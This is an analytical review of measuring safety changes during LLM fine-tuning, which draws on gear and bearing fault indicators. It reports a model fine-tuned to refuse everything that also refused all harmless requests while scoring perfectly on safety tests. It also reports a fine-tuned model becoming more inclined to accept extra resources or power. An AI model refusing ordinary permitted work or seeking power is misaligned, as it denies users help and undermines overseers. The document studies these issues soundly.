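A sensor in the oil line, which measures the mass of passing metal particles, responded to all 17 failures. The total mass averaged about 40 milligrams at the end of a test, excluding three gear sets with much more debris. Accumulated mass cannot fall unless someone resets the counter, so it is an attractive check on an indicator that can fall. But the three excluded sets had no obvious extra damage to explain their debris, and a single sensor measured particles from two sets of gears and their bearings, so the mass was a rough guide to how badly any one gear was damaged.

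Success with pitting does not carry over to every fault. In *Comparative Study of Vibration Condition Indicators for Detecting Cracks in Spur Gears*, Nanadic, Ardis and colleagues started a crack in one tooth of each of ten gears. They glued sensors to both faces of the tooth, with fine wires that broke as the crack advanced, so they knew its length on each face while the gear was running. Plain RMS was the most reliable of five indicators at detecting small cracks, perhaps because each gear had its own baseline test. NA4 did very well on some gears and badly on others. (The paper's formula for NA4 averages the squared variances, while the original squares the average.) All five indicators depended at most weakly on crack length.

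### Load changes that look like damage

Kurtosis does not depend on the overall amplitude of the signal, but NA4* does by design. If a change in load multiplies the amplitude of all the vibration by a, the numerator grows by a factor of a⁴ while the locked denominator stays the same. A 20% increase in amplitude therefore multiplies the reading by 2.07, taking a healthy gear from 3 to 6.2. Several NASA papers used 7 as the threshold for pitting.

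This happened in the spiral bevel test, where a sharp change in speed and load at about 8.75 hours more than doubled NA4 and NA4*, even though the engineers had held speed within a 6% band and load within 18%. The pit had grown past three quarters of the tooth at about the same time, so some of the rise from 7 to 17 may be due to load. FM4 also changed with speed and load, so ignoring loudness did not fully protect it.

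Restarts cause similar errors. *A Comparison of Vibration and Oil Debris Gear Damage Detection Methods* (Dempsey, 2000) describes a 228-hour test in which the rig stopped ten times. NA4 spiked when the engineers reapplied the load after the restarts, although there was no new damage. With thresholds of 7 for NA4 and 4.45 for FM4, NA4 gave the most false alarms and signaled the real pitting later than FM4 and the oil sensor did. Restarting also affected the oil sensor when one large chip, apparently trapped in the line, came loose and made the accumulated mass jump. Dempsey therefore set an alarm on how fast the mass grew, with a threshold of 0.005 milligrams per minute.

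Dempsey and Zakrajsek (2001), in *Minimizing Load Effects on NA4 Gear Vibration Diagnostic Parameter*, then tried restarting the average whenever the load changes by 10% or the rig starts again after a stop. Their version discards the old variances and begins a new average with the current record. The first reading after a reset is therefore the ordinary kurtosis of the residual signal, and later readings compare the gear with its condition since the reset. When they varied the load on a gear set that had no pitting before or after the test, the original NA4 rose and fell with the load, while the version with resets hardly changed.

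In three further tests with pitting, the new version rose when severe pitting began and then lost sensitivity as the damage spread, as FM4 does. It lost sensitivity because a reset after the damage has begun makes the damaged gear its own baseline. In one test, the engineers found severe pitting on one tooth of each gear after 14,369 minutes. They stopped four more times to inspect the gears before ending the test at 15,136 minutes, when three teeth on each were severely pitted. Every restart began a new average from a gear in worse condition, so stopping for inspections contributed to the loss of sensitivity.

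A less drastic remedy would be to keep a separate healthy baseline for each combination of load and speed, as Zakrajsek and colleagues recommended in 1994. The indicator would then compare the gearbox with its healthy state at the same load and speed, and could stay high as the damage spread. This remedy requires records of the healthy gearbox under every condition in which it will run, and a reliable measurement of torque.

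### Adding up kurtosis over time

Another repair keeps the falling indicator but adds up its readings, so that an early peak still counts later. The spiral bevel test had already produced a similar measure by accident. Zakrajsek and colleagues computed a companion to NA4, called NB4, from the envelope of the vibration around the mesh frequency. Its denominator, a variance averaged over the run, rose steadily from the first small pit to the end, without visible disturbance from load or speed. At least in that one test, the growth that made NA4 fade was a useful record of accumulated damage.

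Buzzoni, Soave and colleagues, in *A diagnostic protocol for the monitoring of bearing fault evolution*, built such an indicator for bearings on purpose. They began with correlated kurtosis, which responds to impacts that repeat at a chosen interval. In its simplest form, for a signal s and an interval of T samples, it is

Σ (sₙ sₙ₋T)² / (Σ sₙ²)²

Choosing T to match the time between balls passing an outer-race defect makes it respond to that kind of fault. Before computing it, they filtered the signal so as to make its value as large as possible. If ψₖ is the result for record k and ψ₀ is its healthy average, the cumulative indicator is

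βⱼ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψⱼ)/j − ψ₀

They applied this to the week-long Cincinnati test in which an outer race failed. β climbed much more smoothly than the raw values, which fluctuated late in the test. It crossed its first alarm threshold at 106 hours, compared with 108 for a moving average of the same values. A second version, using a measure that compares the signal to a regular train of impulses, crossed at about 105 hours, compared with 116 for the moving average. Nobody opened the bearing at those times, so it is unknown whether the earlier crossings are closer to the true start of the fault.

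β can fall, although Buzzoni and colleagues describe it as monotonically increasing. It is a running mean, so it rises only when the newest value is above the mean so far. Suppose an indicator reads 3 for 100 records, 20 for the next 20, and then 3 again because the damage has spread. The mean reaches 5.8 at the end of the peak and falls to 4.9 after another 60 records. Their plots include falling curves for the intervals that correspond to inner-race and ball faults, which they take as a sign that those faults were absent. But a running mean could also fall on a failing bearing if the underlying indicator peaked early.

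A running sum of each reading's excess over the baseline, with negative values set to zero, cannot fall. In the same example it reaches 340 and stays there. It does not fall after a repair either, so the operator must reset it when someone replaces the part. It also rises with every chance reading above the baseline, even on a sound machine, so it will score well on any test that rewards a steady rise.

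## How to tell a real peak from noise

Random variation in the readings can also produce a peak, even when the system itself hasn't changed. An engineer who takes readings from a gear every minute can see how much an indicator fluctuates from one reading to the next. But a fine-tuning run may give only five checkpoints, each scored on a few hundred prompts, and a curve with so few points can easily rise and fall by chance.

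### The error in a rate and in a difference

Suppose a model has a harmfulness rate of p on n prompts. If the prompts are a random draw from all the requests of interest, the standard error of the rate, which is its typical distance from the rate over all such requests, is

√[ p(1 − p)/n ].

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.3 points for a harmfulness rate of 12% and 1.9 points for a rate of 8%. If the two samples are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the difference has a standard error of 3.0 points. A drop from 12% to 8% is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

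Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time. By that rule, a study would need about 880 prompts per checkpoint to detect the drop. With Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

Developers usually put the same prompts to every checkpoint, which calls for a paired test. An unusually provocative set of prompts raises both rates, so much of the error cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference depends on how many prompts changed label. The judge marked 24 answers as harmful at the first checkpoint (12%) and 16 at the second (8%). If 10 prompts went from harmful to harmless and 2 went the other way, the standard error is 1.7 points and the drop is 2.3 standard errors. If 20 became harmless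 and 12 became harmful, the standard error is 2.8 points and the drop is only 1.4 standard errors. The rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't run the test from the rates alone.

Pairing does not remove the randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. A developer can reduce prediction noise by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, sampling two answers per prompt cuts the variance of a single model's score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Further sampling cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the data noise remains. Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the sampling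 temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), since that changes the behaviour under test.

Error estimates need a further correction when prompts are related. Six paraphrases of one question carry less information than six separate questions, so Kaplan computes intervals by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

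### The highest of many checkpoints

People looking for a peak start with the highest reading, which is usually too high when readings are noisy. If ten checkpoints all have a true harmfulness rate of 10%, and each is scored on its own 200 prompts, each reading has a standard error of 2.1 points. On average, the highest reading is 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, at about 13%, and the lowest is at about 7%. The highest is equally likely to come from any of the ten checkpoints, so 80% of the time it comes from one between the first and the last, and the curve appears to rise and then fall. With five checkpoints, this happens 60% of the time.

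An ordinary test between the highest and lowest checkpoints does not protect against this. In the example, the gap between them averages 6.5 points, or 2.2 standard errors of a difference, and is significant at the 5% level about 60% of the time. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the spread, but it also reduces the standard error in a paired test, so the problem remains.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 trials. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, lowered this rate to 4%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests in one step whether all the averages are equal, gave a rate of 5%. With ten checkpoints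 there are 45 pairs, so the correction matters more. For yes-or-no labels, Mandujano Reyes suggests checking the result with the Friedman test, which uses only the ranking of the models on each question.

Selection also exaggerates the size of real effects. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made one model about 18 points less likely to turn down extra resources or power. This was among the clearest shifts in the run, so Kaplan wrote new questions for it. The new estimate was 12 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17. The first interval was about 7 to 30, so the two results are compatible, and one would expect some shrinkage after choosing a large effect.

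### How much the scores move when little has changed

The formulas above account for randomness in prompts and answers, but not in training. A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this affects safety scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They trained each combination for five epochs with each of five seeds. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the questions in each dataset, for a total of 150 checkpoints. They scored each model by the share of 440 unsafe SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled.

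The widest gap came from Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Near these scores, 440 prompts give a standard error of 2 points, so five independent readings would typically span less than 5 points. The seeds also shared their prompts, which should narrow the span further. Fraser and colleagues chose this case as the most extreme, so it overstates the usual effect of a seed, but it shows that a single run can be off by several points. If one run scored 0.82 at the fourth epoch and returned to the average at the fifth, its curve would have a peak that the other runs lacked.

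The same checkpoint gave different scores when the researchers tested it five times at a temperature of 0.7, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One Llama checkpoint, asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, scolded the user in one response and wrote racist remarks in the other.

Temperature also affected the fine-tuned Llama models, whose average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 than at 0. However, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run at each setting could have shown the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on Mistral. The content of the training data made a much larger difference. Llama models trained on their own answers were far less harmful than those trained on the human-written ones. After one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was on average safer than the original,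 but by the end of training it was slightly less safe.

For the four combinations trained on the original answers, the average over five seeds rose or stayed level with further epochs, so none of the averaged curves peaked and then fell.

Scores also move between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They then trained 20 such models, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with only one run can therefore roughly estimate the noise from its last checkpoints. This evidence comes from tests of ability and may not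 carry over to refusals. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise but also flattens any narrow peak.

### Counting reversals

When a turn is large compared with the noise, confirming it takes hardly any statistics. In *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, Dwyer (2026) trained a very small language model (4.26 million parameters) on simple stories with six seeds, and recorded the loss on unseen stories at 21 points in training. The average loss fell from 8.36 to 2.80 after 4 million tokens, then rose to 3.90 by 20 million. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.04 at the checkpoints where he reports it, so the later rise of 1.10 is far outside the noise. The loss directly measures how well the model predicts unseen text, so the rise means the model itself got worse.

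Dwyer also counted backslides, meaning checkpoints where the loss was higher than at the one before. The average count was 0.5 at interval 5, 3.0 at interval 8, 4.8 at intervals 12 and 15, and 3.0 at the end. These figures are consistent with counting over a moving window of five intervals, the window he used for volatility. On a flat curve with independent noise, each reading is as likely to be above the previous one as below it, so a window of five would contain 2.5 backslides on average. A count of 4.8 therefore indicates a sustained rise, while a count of 3.0 is close to what a noisy plateau would give. A backslide alone is not a reliable sign of instability, because backslides are also common in a model that has stopped changing.

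His analysis of variance strongly rejected the idea that the loss was the same at all 21 points (F = 10,031). That result doesn't establish a reversal, since a loss that fell steadily throughout would also give a huge F. A test for a reversal must check the direction of change on each side of it.

### Why a quadratic term is not enough

The traditional method fits a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², and checks whether c differs significantly from zero. Simonsohn (2018) showed in *Two Lines* that this method gives the wrong answer every time in some situations, for example by finding a turn in y = log(x), which only rises.

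Harmfulness during fine-tuning could easily rise steeply and then plateau. For example, invented rates of 5, 22, 27, 29, 30 and 31% at epochs 0 to 5 rise at every step. The best-fitting parabola nevertheless peaks at about 32% near epoch 3.8 and drops to 29% by epoch 5, and its quadratic term is significant (p = 0.04). A parabola cannot level off, so if it bends enough to follow the steep start, it has to come down later.

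*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reexamines a psychology paper which reported that workers are most creative with moderate use of AI. The finding was based on a significant quadratic term in data from 188 workers and their supervisors. In those data, 38% of the workers were at the low end of the scale, where creativity rose steeply with AI use, and fewer than 10% were at the high end, where it supposedly fell. When Simonsohn removed the workers at the low end, the fitted curve no longer fell at the high end, although the data there had not changed.

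### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. It accepts a rise and fall only if the first slope is positive, the second is negative, and each is significant on its own. The true curve doesn't have to be made of straight lines, because each slope only estimates the average direction on its side. Simonsohn's earlier post *Two-lines* (2017) explains that the fit must also allow a gap between the lines at the break. Forcing them to meet lets data on one side influence the slope on the other, which can make false positives very common.

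The break point comes from a procedure that Simonsohn named Robin Hood. His published code, *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, carries it out as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve and find its highest point within the middle 80% of the x values.
2. Mark the flat region around it, where the curve is within one standard error of that highest point.
3. Split the data at the middle of the flat region, fit the two lines, and record the strength of each slope as z₁ and z₂ (the slope divided by its standard error, ignoring sign).
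4. Move the break to the quantile z₂/(z₁ + z₂) of the x values in the flat region, then fit the lines again.

If z₁ is 6 and z₂ is 2, the break moves to the 25% point of the flat region. This gives more data to the second line, which was the weaker one.

Yair Heller found that the first version of the test gave about 20% false positives in a case where the noise was greater on one side of the break than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary. Harmfulness rates need this correction because, with 200 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 points at a rate of 5% and 3.5 points at 50%. Andrew Gelman, who relayed Heller's example, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) that he does not accept the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates. Readers who agree with him can still use the two slopes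 as estimates and look at their intervals.

A curve with five checkpoints leaves only two or three points for each line, which is far too few. Pooling several runs adds points, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, and robust errors of this kind do not correct for that. The break point also comes from the same data as the slopes. *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014) warns that trying every break and keeping the best-fitting one raises the false-positive rate. Simonsohn's rule is more restrained, but locating the turn on one half of the data and testing the slopes on the other would avoid the problem.

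### Comparing a monotone fit with an unrestricted one

With few checkpoints, a simpler test is to measure how badly a curve that never falls fits the readings. Averaging any neighbouring readings that are in the wrong order, and repeating until none are, gives the closest such curve. Unlike fitting a smooth curve, this method doesn't require choosing how much to smooth, a choice that Simonsohn notes can create or remove an apparent turn.

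Suppose five checkpoints give rates of 4, 9, 12, 10 and 8%, which looks like a clear peak. The last three rates fall, so the monotone fit replaces each with their average, giving 4, 9, 10, 10 and 10%. The unrestricted fit equals the readings, so the two fits differ by 2 points at the third and fifth checkpoints. Dividing the sum of the squared differences, 8, by the squared standard error (4.5 for a rate of 10% on 200 prompts) gives a misfit of 1.8.

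Simulating many sets of readings from the monotone fit, with the same noise, shows how often chance alone would produce a misfit this large. For independent samples, more than a fifth of the simulated sets would have a misfit of at least 1.8, so these five readings are weak evidence of a fall. If the same rates were averages over five runs, and sampling were the only source of noise, the misfit would be 8.9, and chance would produce one that large only about 1% of the time. In practice, runs with different seeds also vary, so the variance should be estimated from the spread between runs. The rise needs a separate check against the closest curve that never rises.

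### A minimum design

To show that a peak is real, a study needs several seeds, because a single run cannot separate the effect of training from chance. It also needs to sample several answers per prompt at the temperature users will encounter, and to compare two samples of answers from the unmodified model. Kaplan made this comparison for every model version, and the two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points on questions about seeking resources or power.

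A researcher should locate the peak in one set of runs and test it in another. With ten runs, the researcher can use five to find the epoch with the highest average harmfulness, then use the other five to measure the rise from the baseline to that epoch and the fall from that epoch to the last. If the true rate is flat, the rise and fall are zero on average, because the chance variation that made that epoch the highest in the first five runs does not carry over to new runs. The held-out data should be whole runs, not individual checkpoints, because checkpoints from one run share its seed.

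Suppose the five falls are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Their average is 3 and the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain. This interval applies to new runs on the same prompts, and a claim about unsafe requests in general would also have to account for the choice of prompts. An interval from −1 to 5 would not establish a fall, but it would still be compatible with a fall of 5 points.

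## Harmful-response rates during fine-tuning and across training stages

A fall in the harmfulness rate can be statistically significant without meaning that the model has become safer. To give a harmful response, a model has to comply with the request and write something coherent, and training can change both at once. If the model's tendency to comply grows while its coherence collapses, the harmfulness rate can rise and then fall, as kurtosis does when a bearing wears.

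### A model that becomes more willing and less coherent

Suppose a developer scores four checkpoints on a set of unsafe requests. Across the checkpoints, the model's tendency to comply rises from 5% to 90%, while the share of coherent responses falls from 98% to 20%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all responses that are coherent and harmful. The last two columns of the table also include errors by a judge that marks some or all of the incoherent text as unsafe.

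| Checkpoint | Willing (%) | Coherent (%) | Coherent and harmful (%) | Reading if 60% of incoherent text is marked unsafe | Reading if all of it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 98 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 40 | 95 | 38 | 41 | 43 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 42 | 66 | 82 |
| 4 | 90 | 20 | 18 | 66 | 98 |

Coherent harmful responses peak at the third checkpoint and then drop by more than half, although willingness never falls. With the judge's errors included, the curve levels off or keeps rising. If w is willingness, c is coherence and u is the share of incoherent responses that the judge marks unsafe, the reading is

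wc + u(1 − c) = u + c(w − u).

As c shrinks, the reading approaches u, regardless of w. At the fourth checkpoint with u = 0.6, incoherent text contributes 48 of the 66 points.

The formula can also produce a peak when willingness has not changed. Suppose willingness stays at 10% while coherence drops from 100% to 50% and then returns to 90%. With u = 0.6, the reading rises from 10% to 35% and then falls to 15%. The model has only lost and mostly regained the ability to write sensible answers, but the readings look like a safety failure followed by a recovery.

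Scoring only the coherent responses removes u and recovers the willingness figures of 5, 40, 70 and 90%, but each successive figure is based on fewer responses. Out of 200 requests, 196 get a coherent response at the first checkpoint and only 40 at the last, where the standard error is 4.7 points. The method also assumes that coherence does not depend on willingness. If a failing model's stock refusals stay coherent but its attempts to comply are gibberish, the coherent responses will understate its willingness.

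The choice of denominator affects the harmful-response rate. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on 1,200 unsafe requests from the AILuminate benchmark. The model produced a final answer to only 765 requests, and 140 of those answers were unsafe, which is 18.3% of the answers but 11.7% of the requests. Latif and colleagues reported the higher figure because a missing answer is not a refusal.

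### How judges score text that makes no sense

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's text less coherent without changing its weights. Latif and colleagues did this with one checkpoint of OLMo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, and scored the results with three judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic; the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench; and Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier.

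| Temperature | Haiku on SORRY-Bench (%) | SORRY-Bench judge (%) | Haiku on AILuminate (%) | Llama Guard 2 on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

The rates from all three judges were fairly steady up to a temperature of 1.0. Above that, the SORRY-Bench judge's rate fell to zero, Llama Guard 2's kept rising, and Haiku's rose and then fell. A developer who relied on the SORRY-Bench judge would conclude that the hottest setting was safe, but Latif and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign of degenerate output. They tested only one model this way, though the results show that incoherent text can push the measured rate up or down, depending on the judge.

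Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fine-tuning can cause the same kind of error. Two of their datasets contain questions with very short answers. ARC has multiple-choice science questions answered with one letter, and BoolQ has reading questions answered with "True" or "False". Some models fine-tuned on these data answered unsafe requests the same way. One, asked for help with destroying the evidence of a murder, replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3 marked the reply as unsafe, as it did many one-character answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that the classifier fails on such pairs of requests and replies because they are unlike its training data. For Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates.

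These errors can be large. Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness rate of 27.0% before fine-tuning, 48.7% at the checkpoint with the best ARC accuracy, and 5.2% at the checkpoint with the best BoolQ accuracy. If most responses at those two checkpoints were a letter or a single word, their rates mainly reflect how the judge treats such answers and are not good measures of willingness.

Judge errors can also make a defence look better than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts the LoRA update after training to keep it close to directions associated with safe behaviour. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on ARC, it reduced the harmfulness rate from 10.7% to 4.8% and lowered accuracy by one point. The model's responses also lost less coherence, so part of the improvement may come from the judge mislabelling fewer incoherent responses as harmful.

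### Five epochs of fine-tuning on harmless data

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on five datasets, none of which was meant to teach harmful behaviour: ARC, BoolQ, Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning). Averaged over the four LoRA settings, harmfulness generally rose in the first and second epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the training task kept improving. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average after fine-tuning.

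The table gives the harmfulness rate of each original model and of its most accurate checkpoint on each task. (Alpaca has no standard measure of accuracy.)

| Model | Original (%) | GSM8K (%) | Science10k (%) | ARC (%) | BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
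| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The most accurate checkpoint, which a developer would normally deploy, was generally the last. Apart from the two Qwen models on ARC, most of these checkpoints are about as safe as the original model or safer. A developer who tested only the final model would miss the higher harmfulness earlier in training. Stopping after one epoch to save money might therefore mean releasing a less safe model.

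The harmful-response rate could have fallen later because the model gave fewer coherent harmful answers, even as it grew more willing to comply with harmful requests. Incoherence would lower the measured rate only if the judge marked gibberish as unsafe less often than coherent responses. Llama Guard 3 seems to do the opposite, at least on short answers, so growing incoherence should have raised the rate. On the ARC and BoolQ runs, a temporary loss of coherence could instead have caused both the rise and the fall.

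That explanation does not work well for tasks that require free text. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, GSM8K and Science10k, harmfulness generally declined over the epochs on all four collections of unsafe requests. Incoherence is less likely on these tasks, so a real recovery is the best explanation for this model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also call the change a recovery and say its mechanism is not yet clear.

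The results for Llama-3.2-1B are harder to interpret. On free-text tasks, its harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the SORRY-Bench judge's compliance score rose overall. The model may have become more willing to comply while giving answers too poor to count as harmful, in which case the drop in harmfulness would hide a decline in safety. One of the two judges may also have been wrong, since judges can disagree even on ordinary text.

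The Qwen models trained on ARC may be cases where measured harmfulness rises while actual harmfulness falls. A model that answers every unsafe request with a single letter gives almost no harmful help, but its measured harmfulness can be higher than before training.

Even a real recovery may be incomplete. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than it was originally on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on requests with clearly harmful intent from the BeaverTails collection. Its overall harmful-response rate of 6.9% was close to the original 5.1%, but combined changes in opposite directions.

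### Runs in which safety keeps getting worse

Other experiments show no recovery. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three models for up to 20 epochs on each of three datasets: 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, GSM8K, and a collection of database queries. They used a classifier called HarmBench to measure the attack success rate, which here is the share of malicious instructions that the model does not refuse. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

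| Training data | Epoch 0 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 0.015 | 0.955 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | 0.015 | 0.076 | 0.094 | 0.145 |
| Code | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.364 | 0.450 |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. In all nine combinations, the rate rose from each reading to the next, or stayed at 1.000 once it got there. The mathematics and code data were harmless, so a steady rise does not require harmful examples.

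Zhang and colleagues explain this through the gradients, which are the directions in which training moves the weights. The directions that matter for safety occupy a small part of the space of possible changes, and the directions that improve performance on the task often point partly against them. Each update for the task therefore pushes the model a little further from its safe behaviour. This explains a steady rise in harmful responses with more training, but not a later recovery.

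They also tested four methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning on the same models and datasets. In 13 of the 36 combinations, attack success was below its original level at epoch 5 but above it by epoch 20. For example, when Mistral-7B was trained on the harmful pairs with one of these methods, attack success fell from 0.236 to 0.105, then rose to 0.183 and 0.298. A developer who tested only at epoch 5 would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer. These methods mix safety examples into the training, so the temporary improvement may well be real.

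Evidence from inside the model also supports a real decline in safety when the training data contain harmful examples. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with its safety-trained version and identified the 50 tokens that the safety-trained version favoured most when replying to harmful questions. They included "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the pretrained model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate to 41.5%.

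They then fine-tuned the safety-trained version on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples. The average probability of the 50 tokens and the share of safe responses both fell steadily over the epochs. Measuring the probabilities doesn't require a judge, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole decline in safe responses. The probabilities alone would not be enough to show that the model had become less safe, because a model that replied to everything with the letter C would also stop using "I" and "cannot".

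### Recovery and persistence in the same model

The steady rises and the recoveries come from different laboratories using different models, requests and judges. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw both patterns in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, when they fine-tuned it on several sets of examples with harmless content, some designed to test whether such data could weaken refusals.

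In runs of 300 steps, one fine-tuning set made the model comply with harmful requests early on, but its refusals later largely returned. A second set had little effect. With a third, the model recovered only partly and was still the most compliant of the three at step 300. Other runs lasted 1,000 steps, or four passes through 1,000 examples. At the end of these, the attack success rate was still 0.94 for the set with the strongest effect, compared with 0.04 for ordinary instruction data and 0.05, 0.16 and 0.23 for three other sets. Seed and sampling noise may explain some of the smaller differences but can hardly explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.94.

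Since the model and the test requests were the same, the content of the training data appears to determine whether the model recovers. *Safety Offset Learning* proposes that refusals return when the model finds a narrow rule that fits the training examples, because it can follow that rule without complying more generally. Without such a rule, the change is broader and lasts. Something similar might explain the recovery in the five-epoch experiments, where a model could first become more compliant in general and later learn to apply the new behaviour only to the task, but nobody has tested this in those experiments.

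The attack success rate in these experiments is the share of responses that contain no refusal phrase from a fixed list. Nonsense rarely contains one, so u is close to 1, and a model that stops making sense appears fully compliant. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also had a judge score each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The model with the 0.94 success rate averaged only 2.47. If its refusals all scored 1, its other responses averaged about 2.6, which means many of them scored well below 5.

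The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers added 2,000 ordinary summaries of conversations to the training data, the attack success rate rose from 0.94 to 0.96, while the average harmfulness score fell from 2.47 to 1.90. The added data made the responses less harmful on average but did not bring back the refusals.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing harmless requests, and still get a perfect safety score. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reply to their harmless examples with a single fixed refusal. Its attack success rate was 0.00 and its average harmfulness score was 1.00, the best possible. But in a separate test it also refused all 200 harmless requests, using the same sentence every time. A version trained on more varied refusals still refused 66.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for the original model. Tests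 that used only harmful requests could not distinguish these models from one that refuses only what it should.

Collapse on a smaller scale may explain an apparent safety improvement that Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, in English or in one of eight translations. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, generally complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. But it also complied with fewer harmless ones, which they take as a possible sign of collapse.

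### Why the curves differ

The experiments differ most clearly in the content of their training data. If the examples are harmful, every epoch rewards harmful compliance, and there is no reason to expect safety to recover. Harmless examples don't reward it directly, so any loss of safety is a side effect that later training can undo or increase. This difference doesn't explain why the two studies that trained on harmless mathematics problems have conflicting results.

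That conflict may be smaller than it looks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The first group measured a harmfulness rate of 6.9% at the most accurate checkpoint, usually the last of five epochs, and the second measured 7.6% at epoch 5. The close match is partly luck, because the two groups used different requests and judges, and their baselines were 5.1% and 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues took no reading between epochs 0 and 5, so they would have missed a peak at epoch 1 or 2, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues stopped at epoch 5, so they could not have seen a later rise. Both sets of readings could therefore be correct if harmfulness rises, falls and then rises again.

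An epoch is also a poor unit for comparing datasets of different sizes. Twenty epochs on 100 harmful pairs present 2,000 examples, counting repeats, while one epoch on GSM8K presents about 7,500. The almost complete loss of safety within five epochs on the harmful pairs took only 500 presentations. A chart with epochs on the horizontal axis makes this look longer than two epochs on GSM8K, which present about 15,000 examples.

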